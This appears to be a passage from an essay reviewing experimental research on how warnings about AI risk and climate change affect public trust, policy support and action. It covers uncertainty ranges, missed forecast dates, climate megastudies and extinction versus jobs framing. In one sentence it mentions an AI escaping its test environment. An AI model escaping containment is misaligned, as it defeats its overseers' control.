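Players can't force anyone else to pay, but voters can support a safety law that every company must obey. Voters therefore have much less incentive to let others pay, and they give up nothing by telling a pollster they favour the law. So the collapse of cooperation in Magdeburg is better evidence about treaties and voluntary promises between companies than about public opinion. Barrett and Dannenberg conclude that countries shouldn't rely on fear of a disaster with an uncertain threshold and need ways to enforce agreements.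 Their example is the Montreal Protocol on the ozone layer, which restricted trade with countries that stayed out.

The games may also overstate how much the public would cooperate. Players can't turn their attention elsewhere, so the games can't show whether people would stop following an issue. And the disaster comes within the session, whereas one caused by AI might take decades. Luistro Jonsson and Jonsson note earlier experiments in which people cooperated less when the rewards came later. A long AI timeline might therefore reduce effort, even if uncertainty about it did not.

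Players usually know the odds, too, since they can see the wheel or the die. Deep uncertainty might harm cooperation more. *‘Tipping points’ confuse and can distract from urgent climate action* (2024) argues that deep uncertainty and abstractness make climate tipping points ineffective at triggering action. Hurlstone and colleagues cite a laboratory experiment in which cooperation also suffered when players didn't know the odds.

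Most of the players were students, and the few comparisons with other people suggest caution in generalizing from them. Luistro Jonsson and Jonsson found that Swedes paid more as soon as there was a threat, but Filipinos, who live with far more natural disasters, did not pay significantly more until after a check. They also found that groups that narrowly missed the target paid less in the next round before their contributions recovered. If voters reacted to an AI accident in the same way, their support for safety policy might be weakest just after a narrow escape, when politicians would expect it to peak.

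Players who can communicate seem to give up less easily. *Communicating sentiment and outlook reverses inaction against collective risks* describes a game in which sharing feelings and expectations led to better results, even in culturally mixed groups. Communication made no difference to determined free riders, but players who were already inclined to contribute kept doing so even when their group had fallen behind and was close to failing.

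## Does admitting uncertainty weaken a warning?

In the cooperation games, researchers told the players how uncertain the target was, but someone who warns the public about AI has to decide how much of the uncertainty about dates to mention. They could give a range, such as 2030 to 2060, report that experts disagree, or admit that nobody knows enough to give even a range. Many scientists and journalists avoid all three because they expect the public to trust them less if they admit uncertainty.

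They have some reason to worry. Historians argue that a handful of scientists, the "merchants of doubt", delayed public concern about global warming by calling the science too uncertain to act on. But those scientists were trying to persuade people that no action was needed. Someone who gives an uncertain date for a danger she believes in may get a different response.

### Giving a range

van der Bles, van der Linden and colleagues (2020), in *The effects of communicating uncertainty on public trust in facts and numbers*, tested ranges in four online experiments with 4,249 people, and then on the BBC News website. In the first experiment, people read a short text about unemployment in Britain, tigers in India or global warming since 1880. Everyone who got the unemployment text read an official estimate of 1,484,000. One group read nothing more. Another also read that the number was between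 1,413,000 and 1,555,000, and a third read that it "could be somewhat higher or lower".

Both additions made people see the number as more uncertain, but the range reduced trust much less. The table shows the pooled effects from the four online experiments, in standard deviations, compared with people who read the estimate alone.

| Effect on | Range in numbers | Uncertainty in words |
|---|---|---|
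| Trust in the number | −0.15 | −0.55 |
| Trust in the source | −0.03 (not significant) | −0.21 |

The BBC experiment came closer to everyday life. In October 2019, the BBC website randomly showed readers different versions of a real story about unemployment, and 1,531 of them answered questions about it. Readers who saw "3.9% (between 3.7% and 4.1%)" thought the figure slightly less certain than readers who saw only 3.9%, but they trusted the figure and the statisticians behind it about as much. *The effects of communicating uncertainty around statistics, on public trust* (Kerr, van der Bles and colleagues, 2023) found much the same with Covid-19 statistics and 10,519 people. A range may have slightly lowered trust in the number, but it made no difference to trust in the source.

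AI forecasts have much wider ranges than unemployment figures, so it matters whether width affects trust. In their second online experiment, van der Bles and colleagues halved the range for some readers and doubled it for others, with matching changes to the wording ("slightly" or "a lot" higher or lower). People did not see the number as significantly more uncertain when the uncertainty was greater. They trusted the least uncertain versions slightly more than the original ones, but they trusted the most uncertain versions no less than either. Most readers probably didn't know what counts as a wide range for unemployment, and even the doubled range extended only about 10% either side of the estimate.

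A third experiment used a range more like those for AI. Readers learned that unemployment had fallen by 116,000, with a range of 17,000 to 215,000, so the highest figure was more than 12 times the lowest. Those who saw the estimate and the range together trusted the numbers about as much as those who saw the estimate alone. Those who saw only the range trusted them less, by about a third of a standard deviation. For AI, this suggests that people would trust "around 2050, but it could be 2039 or 2065" more than "some time between 2039 and 2065". I wouldn't rely on this too heavily, though, because details of format had inconsistent effects. Writing the uncertainty as "±99,000" lowered trust in this experiment, but a similar format did not lower it in the next experiment, which was about migration.

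The migration experiment also tested whether people who dislike a subject are more likely to treat uncertainty as a reason for distrust. People with negative attitudes to immigration trusted the official figures less to begin with, but presenting the figures as a range didn't reduce their trust any more than it did other people's.

However, an average can hide opposite reactions. *Communicating uncertainty about facts, numbers and science* describes earlier research on environmental health risks, in which giving a range made officials seem honest and competent to 25–49% of people, depending on the study, and dishonest and incompetent to 8–20%. So a campaigner who gives a range may gain the trust of some listeners and lose the trust of a smaller number.

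### Forecasts with and without limits

All these experiments used statistics about the past or present, which someone could in principle count. People may be more forgiving of uncertainty about the future. They don't expect tomorrow's temperature to match the forecast exactly, and a scientist who claims to know the exact sea level in a hundred years may sound less believable than one who gives a range.

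Lauren Howe, Jon Krosnick and colleagues tested this on a nationally representative sample of 1,174 American adults. One group read that global warming would raise sea levels by about four feet over the next 100 years. A second group also read a worst case, and a third also read both a worst case of seven feet and a best case of one foot. According to Stanford News' *Stanford research shows how uncertainty in scientific predictions can help and harm* (2019), the share of people with high trust in scientists was 7.9 percentage points higher in the third group than in the first. The research team's account, *Can acknowledging uncertainty make scientists more persuasive?*, adds that the third group thought sea level rise was a more serious problem than the first group did.

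Half the participants then read that storm surge could make the effects worse "in unpredictable ways". This removed the benefit of the range. The share with high trust was 4.9 points lower than among people who had read only the four-foot estimate.

Howe and her colleagues conclude that scientists do better to discuss uncertainty that has limits than uncertainty that has none. The evidence for this is suggestive but not strong. The researchers tested three versions of the prediction, each with and without the second statement, so each of the six groups had just under 200 people if they divided the sample evenly. With groups that small, the margin of error can be nearly ten points, so either result alone could be mostly chance. The gap of about 13 points between them is harder to attribute to chance. Besides admitting ignorance, the storm surge statement raised a new danger that scientists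 could describe only vaguely, and some readers may have taken that as scaremongering.

If the finding holds for AI, "experts think it will probably be between 2039 and 2065" should work better than "it could be any time". But an honest speaker may not be able to give a range with firm limits. The median expert on the Forecasting Research Institute's panel put no more than half of the probability between those two dates, and the AI Futures Project's two best-known forecasters expect AGI before 2039. A speaker who gives 2039 to 2065 leaves out forecasters she should probably mention, but a range as wide as 2027 to 2100 tells listeners little more than that nobody knows.

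### Reporting that experts disagree

Most researchers test one kind of uncertainty at a time. Gustafson and Rice (2019), in *The Effects of Uncertainty Frames in Three Science Communication Topics*, compared several kinds in one experiment with 2,247 Americans. Each person read an invented news article about a threat to millions of farm workers, which came from climate change, laws on labelling genetically modified food, or vibrating machinery. One version of each article mentioned no uncertainty. The others added one of the following:

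- the size of the effect was somewhere between 5% and 22%
- much was still unknown
- future research might change the findings
- some experts disagreed

Readers could tell these kinds of uncertainty apart, but most kinds made no significant difference to what people believed, how credible they found the source or what they intended to do. Expert disagreement was the exception. In the climate article, it lowered belief in the threat by 0.20 standard deviations and the credibility of the source by 0.25, compared with the version that mentioned no uncertainty. In the article on machinery, it made the source less credible than the other kinds of uncertainty did. In the article on food labelling, no version differed reliably from the others.

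Gustafson and Rice found that admitting "much is still unknown" did not significantly lower belief or credibility on any of the three topics, which doesn't fit well with Howe's result. Perhaps readers treat that phrase as routine modesty, whereas storm surge gave them something specific to doubt. Each version of each article also had only about 150 readers, so the study could have missed a small loss of trust.

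They think disagreement has this effect because someone who would rather not believe in climate change can now point to scientists who agree with him. They add that a single article may understate the effect, because people see the same message in the news for years.

Disagreement over AI timelines may do less harm than this. In the climate article, the dissenting scientists thought climate change wasn't causing the farmers' problems at all. Experts who argue over whether AGI will arrive in 2033 or 2050 mostly agree that it is coming. A listener could reasonably conclude that the danger is real and only the date is uncertain. But few listeners who hear only that "experts disagree about AI" will separate disagreement about the date from disagreement about the danger, particularly as experts disagree about both.

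Field (2025), in *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?*, surveyed 111 AI experts and found two camps, one that saw AI as a controllable tool and one that saw it as an uncontrollable agent. Yet 78% agreed that technical AI researchers should be concerned about catastrophic risks. A campaigner could truthfully report either the split or the agreement. On climate change, Gustafson and Rice cite a good deal of evidence that people respond to hearing that scientists agree, so it would be sensible to mention the agreement before the argument about dates. Field's sample is small, though, and agreeing that researchers should be concerned isn't the same as agreeing on any policy.

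Ignorance may explain some of the experts' disagreement. Only 21% of them had heard of instrumental convergence, the idea that AI systems with very different goals would tend to pursue some of the same means, such as keeping themselves running. The public can't tell which dissenting experts have considered the arguments.

There are signs that hearing from the other side weakens warnings about AI too. AI Impacts' *What happens if you present 500 people with an argument* concerns a test of arguments that AI is risky. One reader commented that adding counterarguments "dramatically" reversed the effect. The comments also mention a downward shift after people read that experts put "substantial credence (e.g. 5%)" on human extinction. That could happen if many people had already guessed a higher figure and found 5% reassuring. These comments are weak evidence, and a counterargument goes further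 than an admission of doubt, but they suggest that an expert's number can lower concern when the audience was more worried than the expert.

### Whether there is still time

An uncertain forecast can sound like bad or good news, depending on which possibility the speaker emphasizes. For example, "we may have only five years" and "we may still have twenty years" could describe the same forecast.

Morton, Rabinovich and colleagues (2011), in *The future that may (or may not) come*, tested something similar with predictions about climate change. Greater uncertainty made people less willing to behave in environmentally friendly ways when the text emphasised possible losses, but more willing when it emphasised that the losses might not happen. In the second of their two experiments, people who read the hopeful version of an uncertain prediction felt more able to make a difference, which seemed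 to be why they intended to do more.

This is the most direct experimental evidence that uncertainty itself can lead people either to take precautions or to disengage. It also fits the Covid-19 model, in which people give up when they think the harm is nearly unavoidable. An uncertain forecast leaves open the possibility that action will help, but readers may not notice this unless someone points it out.

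The experiments had only 88 and 120 participants. If Morton and colleagues divided them equally between high and low uncertainty and between the two kinds of emphasis, each group had 22 people in the first experiment and 30 in the second. Small experiments tend to find either nothing or an exaggerated effect. Morton and colleagues also measured what people intended to do themselves, and a household that recycles more because it feels hopeful may not feel any differently about a law. I would want to see the result repeated with a couple of thousand people before advising anyone to rewrite a campaign around it. Repeating the experiment would be cheap, and AI timelines would be a good subject for it.

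### A warning about AI that admits uncertainty

The closest thing to a test on AI is an experiment that Battiston and colleagues ran in three countries, using political statements about AI and jobs. Besides the pessimistic statement, they wrote an optimistic one and a balanced one, all in the voice of an imaginary politician. The balanced statement opened by calling the impact of automation and AI uncertain, then listed possible benefits, such as new jobs and higher productivity, and possible harms, such as job losses and profits for "tech tycoons". In it, the politician promised to promote the technology and protect workers from it.

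Among people who read no statement, 64% wanted politicians to intervene. The balanced statement, which admitted uncertainty, still raised this share by 4.0 percentage points, though the pessimistic statement raised it by 6.7. The optimistic statement lowered it by 2.6 points. Most of the balanced statement's effect came from Italy, where it raised the share by 8.5 points. The increases of 2.8 points in the United States and 0.3 in Germany were not statistically significant.

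The effect on mobilisation looks worse. Battiston and colleagues asked all participants whether they would sign one of three Change.org petitions, which called for promoting AI, protecting workers or both. Of those who had read no statement, 45% were willing to sign one. The balanced statement lowered this by 3.5 percentage points and the optimistic one by 3.0, while the pessimistic one had no significant effect. The drop came mainly from people who had no clear opinion about AI and jobs beforehand.

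Almost the whole drop after the balanced statement was in willingness to sign the petition for promoting AI, which fell by 3.4 points. Willingness to sign the worker-protection petition fell by only 1.4 points, which could easily be chance. Most of the people who lost interest would therefore not have been asking for safeguards anyway. The United States is a partial exception, because willingness to sign the worker-protection petition fell significantly there, by 4.4 points. American campaigners therefore have more reason to worry about this result than Italian or German ones.

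At the end of the survey, people could follow a link to sign a petition. Only 320 did, about 3% of the sample, although 43% had said they would. Just over half of the 320 signed the balanced petition, which called the effect of AI on jobs "both a very important and very uncertain topic". Another 36% signed the pessimistic petition and 12% the optimistic one. Admitting uncertainty evidently didn't stop the most motivated people from signing. Battiston and colleagues couldn't link signatures to the statements people had read, so nobody knows whether the balanced statement reduced actual signing as well as stated willingness to sign.

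None of the statements had a lasting effect on policy preferences. When the researchers questioned 2,991 of the participants again about two months later, people who had read different statements wanted much the same policies.

The experiment can't isolate the effect of uncertainty, because the balanced statement mixed good effects with bad. Someone who reads that AI might create jobs has less reason to sign a petition against it, however certain the author sounds. The statement also gave no dates, and its uncertainty was about whether AI will be good or bad for workers. Battiston and colleagues suspect that this kind of uncertainty makes politicians cautious as well, since a party can't tell whose votes to seek if it doesn't know who will gain and lose from AI.

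Nobody appears to have published an experiment that varies the width of an AI forecast. Each text in Menon and Zhang's experiment named a single year. A better test would keep the central date and the danger the same and vary only the range. One group might read that experts expect powerful AI around 2040, a second that they expect it between 2035 and 2045, a third that they expect it between 2028 and 2080, and a fourth that experts can't give a date. Researchers would need to ask people whether they believed the forecast, whether they thought there was time to act, and which policies they supported. Based on the evidence from other subjects, I would expect ranges to reduce trust in the speaker only a little. I am much less sure how they would affect people's sense of urgency, which none of the experiments on trust measured.

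### Dates that pass

A speaker who avoids uncertainty by naming a year takes a different risk, that the year will pass without the event. Even a perfect forecaster would often look wrong. If she gives median dates, meaning the event is as likely to come before each date as after it, about half of them will pass before it happens.

Weather forecasters regularly issue uncertain warnings, and most tornado warnings in the United States turn out to be false alarms. The economists Kevin Simmons and Daniel Sutter found that tornadoes killed and injured more people in areas with a higher rate of false alarms, probably because residents there had learned to ignore the sirens. This is a correlation, but if that explanation is right, false alarms lead to more deaths.

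Admitting uncertainty may protect against this. In a laboratory experiment by the psychologists Jared LeClerc and Susan Joslyn, people decided each night whether to salt a town's roads, using advice that was sometimes a false alarm. They were significantly more likely to follow the advice, and made better decisions, when the forecast included the probability of freezing. Slightly reducing the number of false alarms did not make them significantly more likely to follow it. A dry road in the morning doesn't surprise someone who was told there was a 30% chance of ice.

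The lesson doesn't fully apply to AI, because the people salting roads could check the forecasts every morning, while nobody can check a forecast of superintelligence until it is too late to be useful. AI forecasters can also make short-term predictions, such as how long a software task AI will be able to finish by next December, and let people judge them on those. They have been doing this, and most of their errors so far have been underestimates of AI progress.

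Climate campaigners have had trouble with a different kind of date, the deadline for action. In 2018 the UN's climate panel concluded that holding warming to 1.5 degrees would require the world to cut carbon dioxide emissions by about 45% from 2010 levels by 2030. Headlines soon gave the world 12 years to avoid catastrophe, and some people took this to mean that catastrophe would arrive in 12 years. When such a deadline passes without catastrophe, people may blame the science, even though the scientists never predicted one for that year. Others may accept that the deadline was real and decide that it is now too late. A missed deadline could therefore lead to both scepticism and fatalism, and pollsters would have to word their questions quite carefully to tell them apart.

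Both mistakes are easy to make about AI. "We need a treaty by 2028" is a deadline for action, while "superintelligence could arrive in 2028" is a forecast. A voter who vaguely remembers either one in 2029 is likely to conclude that somebody was wrong. Changing a date can cause confusion even before it passes. When Daniel Kokotajlo revised his forecast, newspapers treated it as the postponement of a catastrophe.

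There is little direct evidence of how the public reacts when a predicted date for AI passes. In mid-2023, the median American in the AIMS survey expected AGI within two years, by mid-2025. Support for more regulation rose between December 2025 and October 2026, so a missed date hasn't obviously turned the public against AI rules. But most people probably don't remember what they told a pollster in 2023, and some may think AGI has already arrived, so this was hardly a false alarm like a tornado siren with no tornado.

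Menon and Zhang's participants could provide a better test, since some of them read the 2026 date and that year is nearly over. If the researchers can still reach both groups, they could check whether the participants who read 2026 now believe AI forecasts less than those who read 2060.

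## Which messages about climate and AI change support, and which change action?

Besides choosing what dates to give in a warning, a campaigner has to decide how frightening to be, whose lives to talk about and what to ask people to do. Few researchers have compared such choices for AI, but climate researchers have compared dozens, some in megastudies. A megastudy is a very large experiment that tests many messages using the same questions and one control group, which reads or watches something unrelated.

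### Eleven messages in 63 countries

Vlasceanu, Doell and colleagues (2024), in *Addressing climate change with behavioral science*, ran the largest of these experiments on climate change. They invited researchers around the world to propose short texts and exercises, and chose 11. Between July 2022 and July 2023, 59,440 people in 63 countries completed one of the 11 or, in the control group, read a passage from *Great Expectations*.

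Everyone then rated four statements about climate change and nine climate policies from 0 to 100, and said whether they would share a post about eating less meat and dairy. Finally, they did a deliberately dull task, in which they had to pick out the numbers with an even first digit and an odd second digit from pages of 60 numbers. The researchers paid for one tree for each page completed, up to eight trees per person.

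| Outcome | Most effective message or exercise | Effect compared with the control group |
|---|---|---|
| Belief in climate change (0–100) | Making climate change feel closer | +2.3 points |
| Support for climate policy (0–100) | Writing a letter to a future generation | +2.6 points |
| Willingness to share the post (yes or no) | A gloomy message about the consequences | +12.1 points |
| Trees planted (0–8) | None | No increase, and four of the 11 reduced it |

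The effect on sharing looks much larger than the others partly because people could only answer yes or no, so a slight change in willingness to share could switch someone's answer. On a scale from 0 to 100, the same change might move their answer by two or three points.

In the letter exercise, people wrote to a child they knew, who would read the letter in the future, and described what they were doing about climate change. This raised policy support among almost everyone, including many people who had doubted climate change, whereas most of the other exercises did little to raise doubters' support. But average support was already about 72 out of 100, so the 2.6-point increase did not turn many opponents into supporters.

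The gloomy message made even sceptics more willing to share the post, but it reduced tree planting. Vlasceanu and colleagues don't list it among the messages that raised policy support, and it seems to have lowered support among people whose belief in climate change was low to moderate.

Vlasceanu and colleagues suggest that some people may have felt helpless, since planting a tree can seem futile against a catastrophe. That would be fatalism in the sense of low response efficacy. But the four exercises that reduced tree planting also took the longest, and people who have just spent several minutes writing a letter may want to finish the survey. When the researchers adjusted for time, some reductions remained, but five of the shorter messages now appeared to increase tree planting. The letter-writing exercise reduced tree planting even though it isn't especially gloomy, which fits impatience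 better than despair.

About half the control group finished all eight pages, so no message could have raised those participants' scores. The number-sorting task also differs from political action, and someone who gives up after four pages might still write to a senator.

### Messages that ask for political action

In *A megastudy of behavioral interventions*, Goldwert, Constantino and colleagues (2026) measured political action more directly. They randomly assigned 31,324 Americans to one of 17 exercises or to a video about tying knots. Participants could then sign a petition, join a climate group's mailing list, write a letter that the researchers delivered to their representative, and donate money provided by the researchers to an environmental group. They could also promise to take other actions later, such as going to a march or backing politicians who favour climate action.

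The most consistently effective exercise combined collective efficacy with the emotional rewards of taking part. People read about successful campaigns, such as the Sunrise Movement's part in the Inflation Reduction Act, and about how taking action can make people happier, then wrote about such experiences. The exercise raised an index of public advocacy, which included joining groups and going to marches, by 10 points out of 100. It also raised an index of political advocacy, made up of petitions, letters and support for politicians, by 6 points.

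Follow-up experiments suggested that neither ingredient worked as well alone as the two did together. People who feel they can win may still need a reason to enjoy trying.

Goldwert and colleagues included the letter to a future generation as a benchmark because it had raised policy support the most in the earlier megastudy, but it did not raise political advocacy. The two experiments used different people and questions, but the contrast is good evidence that support and mobilisation respond to different things. Writing to a child about one's own efforts may strengthen the feeling that somebody ought to act without suggesting that a letter to Congress would achieve anything.

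Another exercise paired a threat with a remedy, as Witte's theory of fear messages recommends, but it was less effective than the one about successful campaigns. It described hurricanes, droughts and heat waves, stressed how unfair it was that the poor would suffer most, and asked whether climate action would make the world more just. That is a weak test of efficacy, since people can think a policy is fair without thinking it will work. Messages about Americans' shared guilt for past emissions, or about benefits such as better health and new jobs, had no detectable effect on any kind of action.

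The indexes mix real actions with promises, so it helps to look separately at writing to a representative and donating, which took effort or money. In the control group, 41% wrote to their representative. The exercise that increased writing most presented protecting the environment as patriotic, a way to preserve the American way of life. It raised the odds of writing by 27%, which takes the share to about 47%. The exercise that increased donations most appealed to people to keep America's natural wonders pure and sacred. It raised the average gift by about 7% of the maximum, and it also worked on Republicans, who hardly responded to most of the others.

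Goldwert and colleagues contacted the participants again two weeks later. Only about a quarter replied, and the researchers found no remaining differences between the groups. With so few replies, they could have missed a small lasting effect, but the study provides no evidence that five minutes of reading and writing has one.

### The most famous messages

Many climate messages are well regarded because researchers often cite the original experiments. *A registered report megastudy on the persuasiveness of the most-cited climate messages* (Voelkel, Ashokkumar and colleagues, 2026) tested the ten most-cited messages. A journal accepted the study's plan before the researchers had results, so it could not reject the paper because the results were disappointing.

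Researchers first repeated three of the famous experiments with 3,216 people and found limited evidence that the messages persuaded anyone. In the main study, with 13,544 Americans, six of the ten messages changed more than one attitude, by 1 to 4 percentage points. Messages worked about equally well on Democrats and Republicans, including those designed for one party. None increased donations.

According to ScienceUpFirst's summary of the study, the most successful messages stressed that scientists agree on climate change and warned readers about fake debates. An appeal to the purity of American land also did well. Both kinds of message changed beliefs more than a neutral text did, but neither increased donations. If a reader's notes on the study are right, the message that changed beliefs most, which was about scientific agreement, raised belief by about 3 points and lowered donations by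 about 4.

The purity result conflicts with Goldwert and colleagues' finding that a purity appeal increased donations. One possible reason is that Goldwert and colleagues asked people to write down whether nature should stay pure, and people who have just argued for something in their own words may find it awkward to keep the money. Whatever the reason, the effect on donations looks too unreliable for a campaigner to base a strategy on.

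In an experiment with 10,527 people in 27 countries, a message about the scientific consensus on human-caused climate change greatly reduced misperceptions of what scientists think. It also slightly strengthened belief in climate change and worry about it, but did not directly increase support for public action.

### Letters from the future

If writing to a child raises policy support, a letter from a child might too, and a language model can write one for every parent. Powdthavee, Pataranutaporn and colleagues (2026) tested this in *AI-Generated Letters from the Future* with American parents whose youngest child was 15 or under. One group read a factual report on two versions of 2050, one with strong climate policies and one without. A second group read about the same two futures in an AI-written letter from a stranger in 2050. A third group gave their child's name, age and location, chose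 a picture of the child as an adult, and read a letter in that child's voice.

Both letters made parents feel more concern for future generations, but neither changed support for a package of climate policies. The estimated effects were −0.01 and −0.05 of a scale point, and the data rule out an increase larger than about 0.2. Parents could also donate a 50-cent bonus, and those who read a letter were 3 or 4 percentage points more likely to do so, a difference that could easily be chance. The letter in the child's voice worked no better than the one in the stranger's voice.

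The analysis covers only the 1,654 parents who opened both futures. If the three groups started out equal in size, about four-fifths of the parents in the report group opened both, compared with three-fifths of those whose letter came from their own child. The parents who persisted with the letters were probably more interested in climate change than the rest, which should have made the letters look more effective than they were. The letters still showed no effect, so the null result is fairly convincing.

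The letters may even have done some harm. In an exploratory analysis, Powdthavee and colleagues found that parents who read either letter thought a good climate future was less likely than parents who read the report did. Moving stories can apparently make people less hopeful even as they make them care more.

This looks different from the result for satellite security, where people who wrote a story about their own lives with an AI's help became much more supportive of policy. Those participants wrote their stories, while the parents only read theirs. Familiarity with the issue probably matters too. Ashkinaze and colleagues found that the stories had less effect on policy support for science funding than for satellite security, and that participants' comments mentioned opinions they already held about twice as often in the science funding experiment (13.7% against 6.5%). Most American parents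 have heard about climate change for decades, so a letter from 2050 is probably less likely to change their views.

Rewording an expert document may do even less. *A Psychological and Linguistic Analysis* describes attempts to make a 2024 report on the state of the climate, subtitled *Perilous Times on Planet Earth*, more persuasive. Language that stressed what people can do brought modest improvements among Democrats, but the researchers found limited evidence that it helped in general.

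### Jobs, children or extinction?

AI safety campaigners have argued for years about whether to tell the public that AI could cause human extinction. Many of them joined the cause because the extinction argument persuaded them. Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues (2025), in *From Catastrophic to Concrete*, think most people respond to it differently. In October 2025 they tested 18 messages on 1,063 Americans, with three messages on each of six themes: jobs, children, inequality, mental health, weapons of mass destruction and existential risk (the danger of human extinction or something comparably final).

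Trippenbach and colleagues used maximum difference scaling. Each person answered 15 questions, each showing four of the 18 messages, so they saw each message about three times. For each question, they picked the message most likely to make them take action, such as signing a petition, and the one least likely to. A message gets a positive score if people pick it as most likely more often than as least likely. This method avoids a common problem with ratings, where people who like a subject give every message about it a high mark.

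Messages about jobs scored highest, followed by messages about children, whose scores varied least from one message to another. Messages about existential risk scored lowest overall. They ranked last or second to last with most groups, although 18- to 24-year-olds ranked them fourth of the six themes.

These scores show only how messages rank against each other. An extinction message could come last and still raise support for regulation by five points, if the others raised it by ten. The study had no control group and didn't measure actions such as signing a petition or contacting someone. People are also not very good at predicting what would move them to act, so the climate megastudies assign messages at random instead of asking people which they prefer.

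The choice of sentences matters as well. The mental health theme scored badly mainly because of one message, written as if by someone whose AI therapist had made them doubt reality. Without it, the theme's average was zero, meaning that people chose the other two messages as best about as often as worst. With only three messages per theme, one clumsy sentence can lower the whole theme's score.

Trippenbach and Scala work for the Seismic Foundation, which studies how to get the public to act on AI risk. Their co-authors work at the agency Blue State and the Centre for Future Generations. The team isn't neutral, since they recommend a campaign about jobs and relationships and use the test to support it. But they also worry about extinction, so they had no reason to want that theme to fail.

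Trippenbach and colleagues offer three psychological reasons for the message's failure: people avoid reminders of death, underestimate exponential growth, and engage more with things that resemble their own experience. The claim about death is the weakest, because Tannenbaum and colleagues found no circumstances in which frightening messages backfired, though most of the messages they pooled were about dangers people can do something about. Experience is a better explanation. Trippenbach and colleagues acknowledge that the 1983 television film *The Day After* moved public opinion on nuclear war, which most viewers had never experienced, but they reply that the audience knew pictures of Hiroshima and that many people remembered the Second World War.

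If they are right, extinction messages should become more persuasive as AI systems cause real incidents. Engagious's August 2026 findings fit that prediction, after its July message had relied on company executives' warnings. A ranking from October 2025 may also be out of date already, because it was made before the public knew of any AI escaping its test environment.

In the paper's focus groups, people cared a lot about losing work to AI, but they rarely connected it with politics and often saw retraining as their own responsibility. A message about jobs can therefore do better than others in a test and still lead people to retrain rather than protest. Stories about children may be better at getting people to look for a political answer. Online searches for "AI regulation" were close to zero until late August 2025, when the press reported that a teenager had taken his own life after confiding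 in a chatbot.

### Do extinction stories distract from everyday harms?

Critics of extinction warnings argue that talk of a speculative catastrophe draws attention away from harms that AI already causes, such as biased decisions, fake pornography and misinformation. *Nature* made this case in a 2023 editorial that asked people to stop talking about "tomorrow's AI doomsday".

*Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms* (Hoes and Gilardi, 2025) reports three experiments with 10,800 people in the United States and Britain, run between February and June 2024. Some participants read five news headlines about AI as a threat to humanity, each with a short introduction. Others read about AI's present harms or its benefits, and a control group read nothing. In the first experiment, everyone then rated what AI was capable of causing. In the second, they rated how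 likely various harms were within ten years and how serious they would be. The third included all three ratings.

| Effect of extinction headlines, compared with no headlines | Earlier experiment | Final experiment |
|---|---|---|
| AI could cause a catastrophe (1–5) | +0.28 | +0.25 |
| AI could cause present-day harms (1–5) | +0.18 | +0.12 (not significant) |
| Present-day harms are likely (1–10) | +0.36 (not significant) | +0.07 (not significant) |
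| Present-day harms are serious (1–10) | −0.42 (borderline) | +0.11 (not significant) |

After correction for multiple comparisons, extinction headlines reliably made people think a catastrophe was more possible, but did not reliably reduce any kind of concern about present harms. The one result that suggested a reduction disappeared in the larger final experiment. People thought present harms were more likely than a catastrophe whichever headlines they had read.

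*Worries about AI are usually complements not substitutes*, an essay from the side worried about extinction, treats the question as settled and adds that people who fear one danger from AI usually fear others too. That seems right for individual readers. But critics also worry about how lawmakers and newspapers divide a limited number of hearings and front pages, which an experiment on individuals can't show.

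The experiment also doesn't settle the argument that Trippenbach and colleagues started. Extinction stories might not reduce concern about bias and job losses, but still do little to get people to sign petitions. Hoes and Gilardi asked about petitions and AI policies in some of their experiments, but their article covers only whether extinction stories distract people from AI's other harms.

### Can extinction warnings win support?

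*Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (Kestin and Soares, 2026) compared the views of 89 audience members before and after an event at Harvard University on 11 March 2026. Nate Soares, president of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, gave a talk based on *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, the book he wrote with Eliezer Yudkowsky. The physicist Greg Kestin then questioned him for about 35 minutes and raised counterarguments.

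Audience members estimated the probability that AI causes extinction or a similarly permanent loss of human power if companies carry on largely unimpeded. The median estimate rose from about 50% to about 70%. The average rose less, from 50.5% to 56.9%, because three-fifths of the audience didn't change their answer. The share who strongly agreed that reducing the risk should be a global priority rose from 73% to 85%.

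Newcomers to the subject changed their estimates most. Of the 15 people who had heard only a little about it, nine raised their estimate and none lowered it. Among ten self-described experts, none raised their estimate and two lowered it. This fits the climate and satellite results, in which messages had more effect on people with less settled opinions.

The study has no control group, the speaker co-wrote it, and people who go to a talk with that title on a weekday evening are not typical. Some may have felt obliged to agree after an hour with the speaker. Still, the result is relevant to fatalism, because the audience became both more convinced that AI would end in disaster if nobody intervened and more supportive of making it a priority. They showed no sign of giving up after hearing about a 70% chance of catastrophe. However, "should be a priority" is easy to agree with, and nobody asked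 them what they would do about it.

In *Americans want regulation or prohibition of superhuman AI*, a poll by the campaign group Future of Life Institute, respondents rated "replacement" and "extinction" highest among possible reasons not to develop advanced AI. This seems to contradict the ranking by Trippenbach and colleagues, but the questions differ enough for both results to be true. Someone can think extinction is the best reason not to build superhuman AI, and still find a message about their daughter's chatbot more likely to get them to act.

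There is also some evidence that even a very short explanation can increase support for AI regulation. In a pilot described in *Effective AI Outreach*, people spent an average of three minutes on material about catastrophic AI risks, and 80% then said they had become more supportive of federal regulation. The true share is probably far lower, because participants reported their own change in attitude, and people who have just read something persuasive tend to say that it persuaded them. In the climate megastudies, which compared readers with a control group, the best messages moved policy attitudes by a few points.

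### Warnings that offer a remedy

The exercise about successful campaigns worked best for climate advocacy, so a warning about AI could include something similar, such as a law that would help or an earlier danger that governments brought under control. In the 63-country megastudy, participants who read about the recovery of the ozone layer and other successes of collective action became more supportive of climate policy, except for sceptics.

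The closest test on AI is an experiment with 1,200 Americans. Three groups read about the danger of an AI catastrophe in a fearful tone, a more hopeful tone or a mixture of the two, and a control group read none of these versions. The fearful version raised people's sense of the risk the most. All three versions raised support for a federal agency that would regulate AI much as the Food and Drug Administration regulates medicines. The hopeful version raised support slightly more than the others, apparently because it made people more confident that regulation would work, but the differences between the three were not statistically significant. With about 300 people in each group, the experiment could have been too small to detect a modest advantage for the hopeful version.

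Frightening messages had their clearest advantage in support for a six-month pause in AI development. Perhaps people need less faith in officials to want something stopped than to want a new agency. If so, a frightening message might work best in a campaign for a pause and a more hopeful one in a campaign for an inspectorate, though one experiment is weak evidence. Both fear and hope made people say they were more likely to look for information and talk about the subject, which is at least a step towards action.

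The hope has to be about the remedy, because hope about the technology can reduce support for regulation. In an experiment with 2,142 Americans, Brodeur, Cook and Valenta (2025, *Perceptions of Artificial Intelligence and Environmental Sustainability*) found that people who read positive messages about AI's effect on the environment became less supportive of regulation and more supportive of subsidies for AI. The optimistic political statement in Battiston and colleagues' experiment also lowered demand for politicians to step in.

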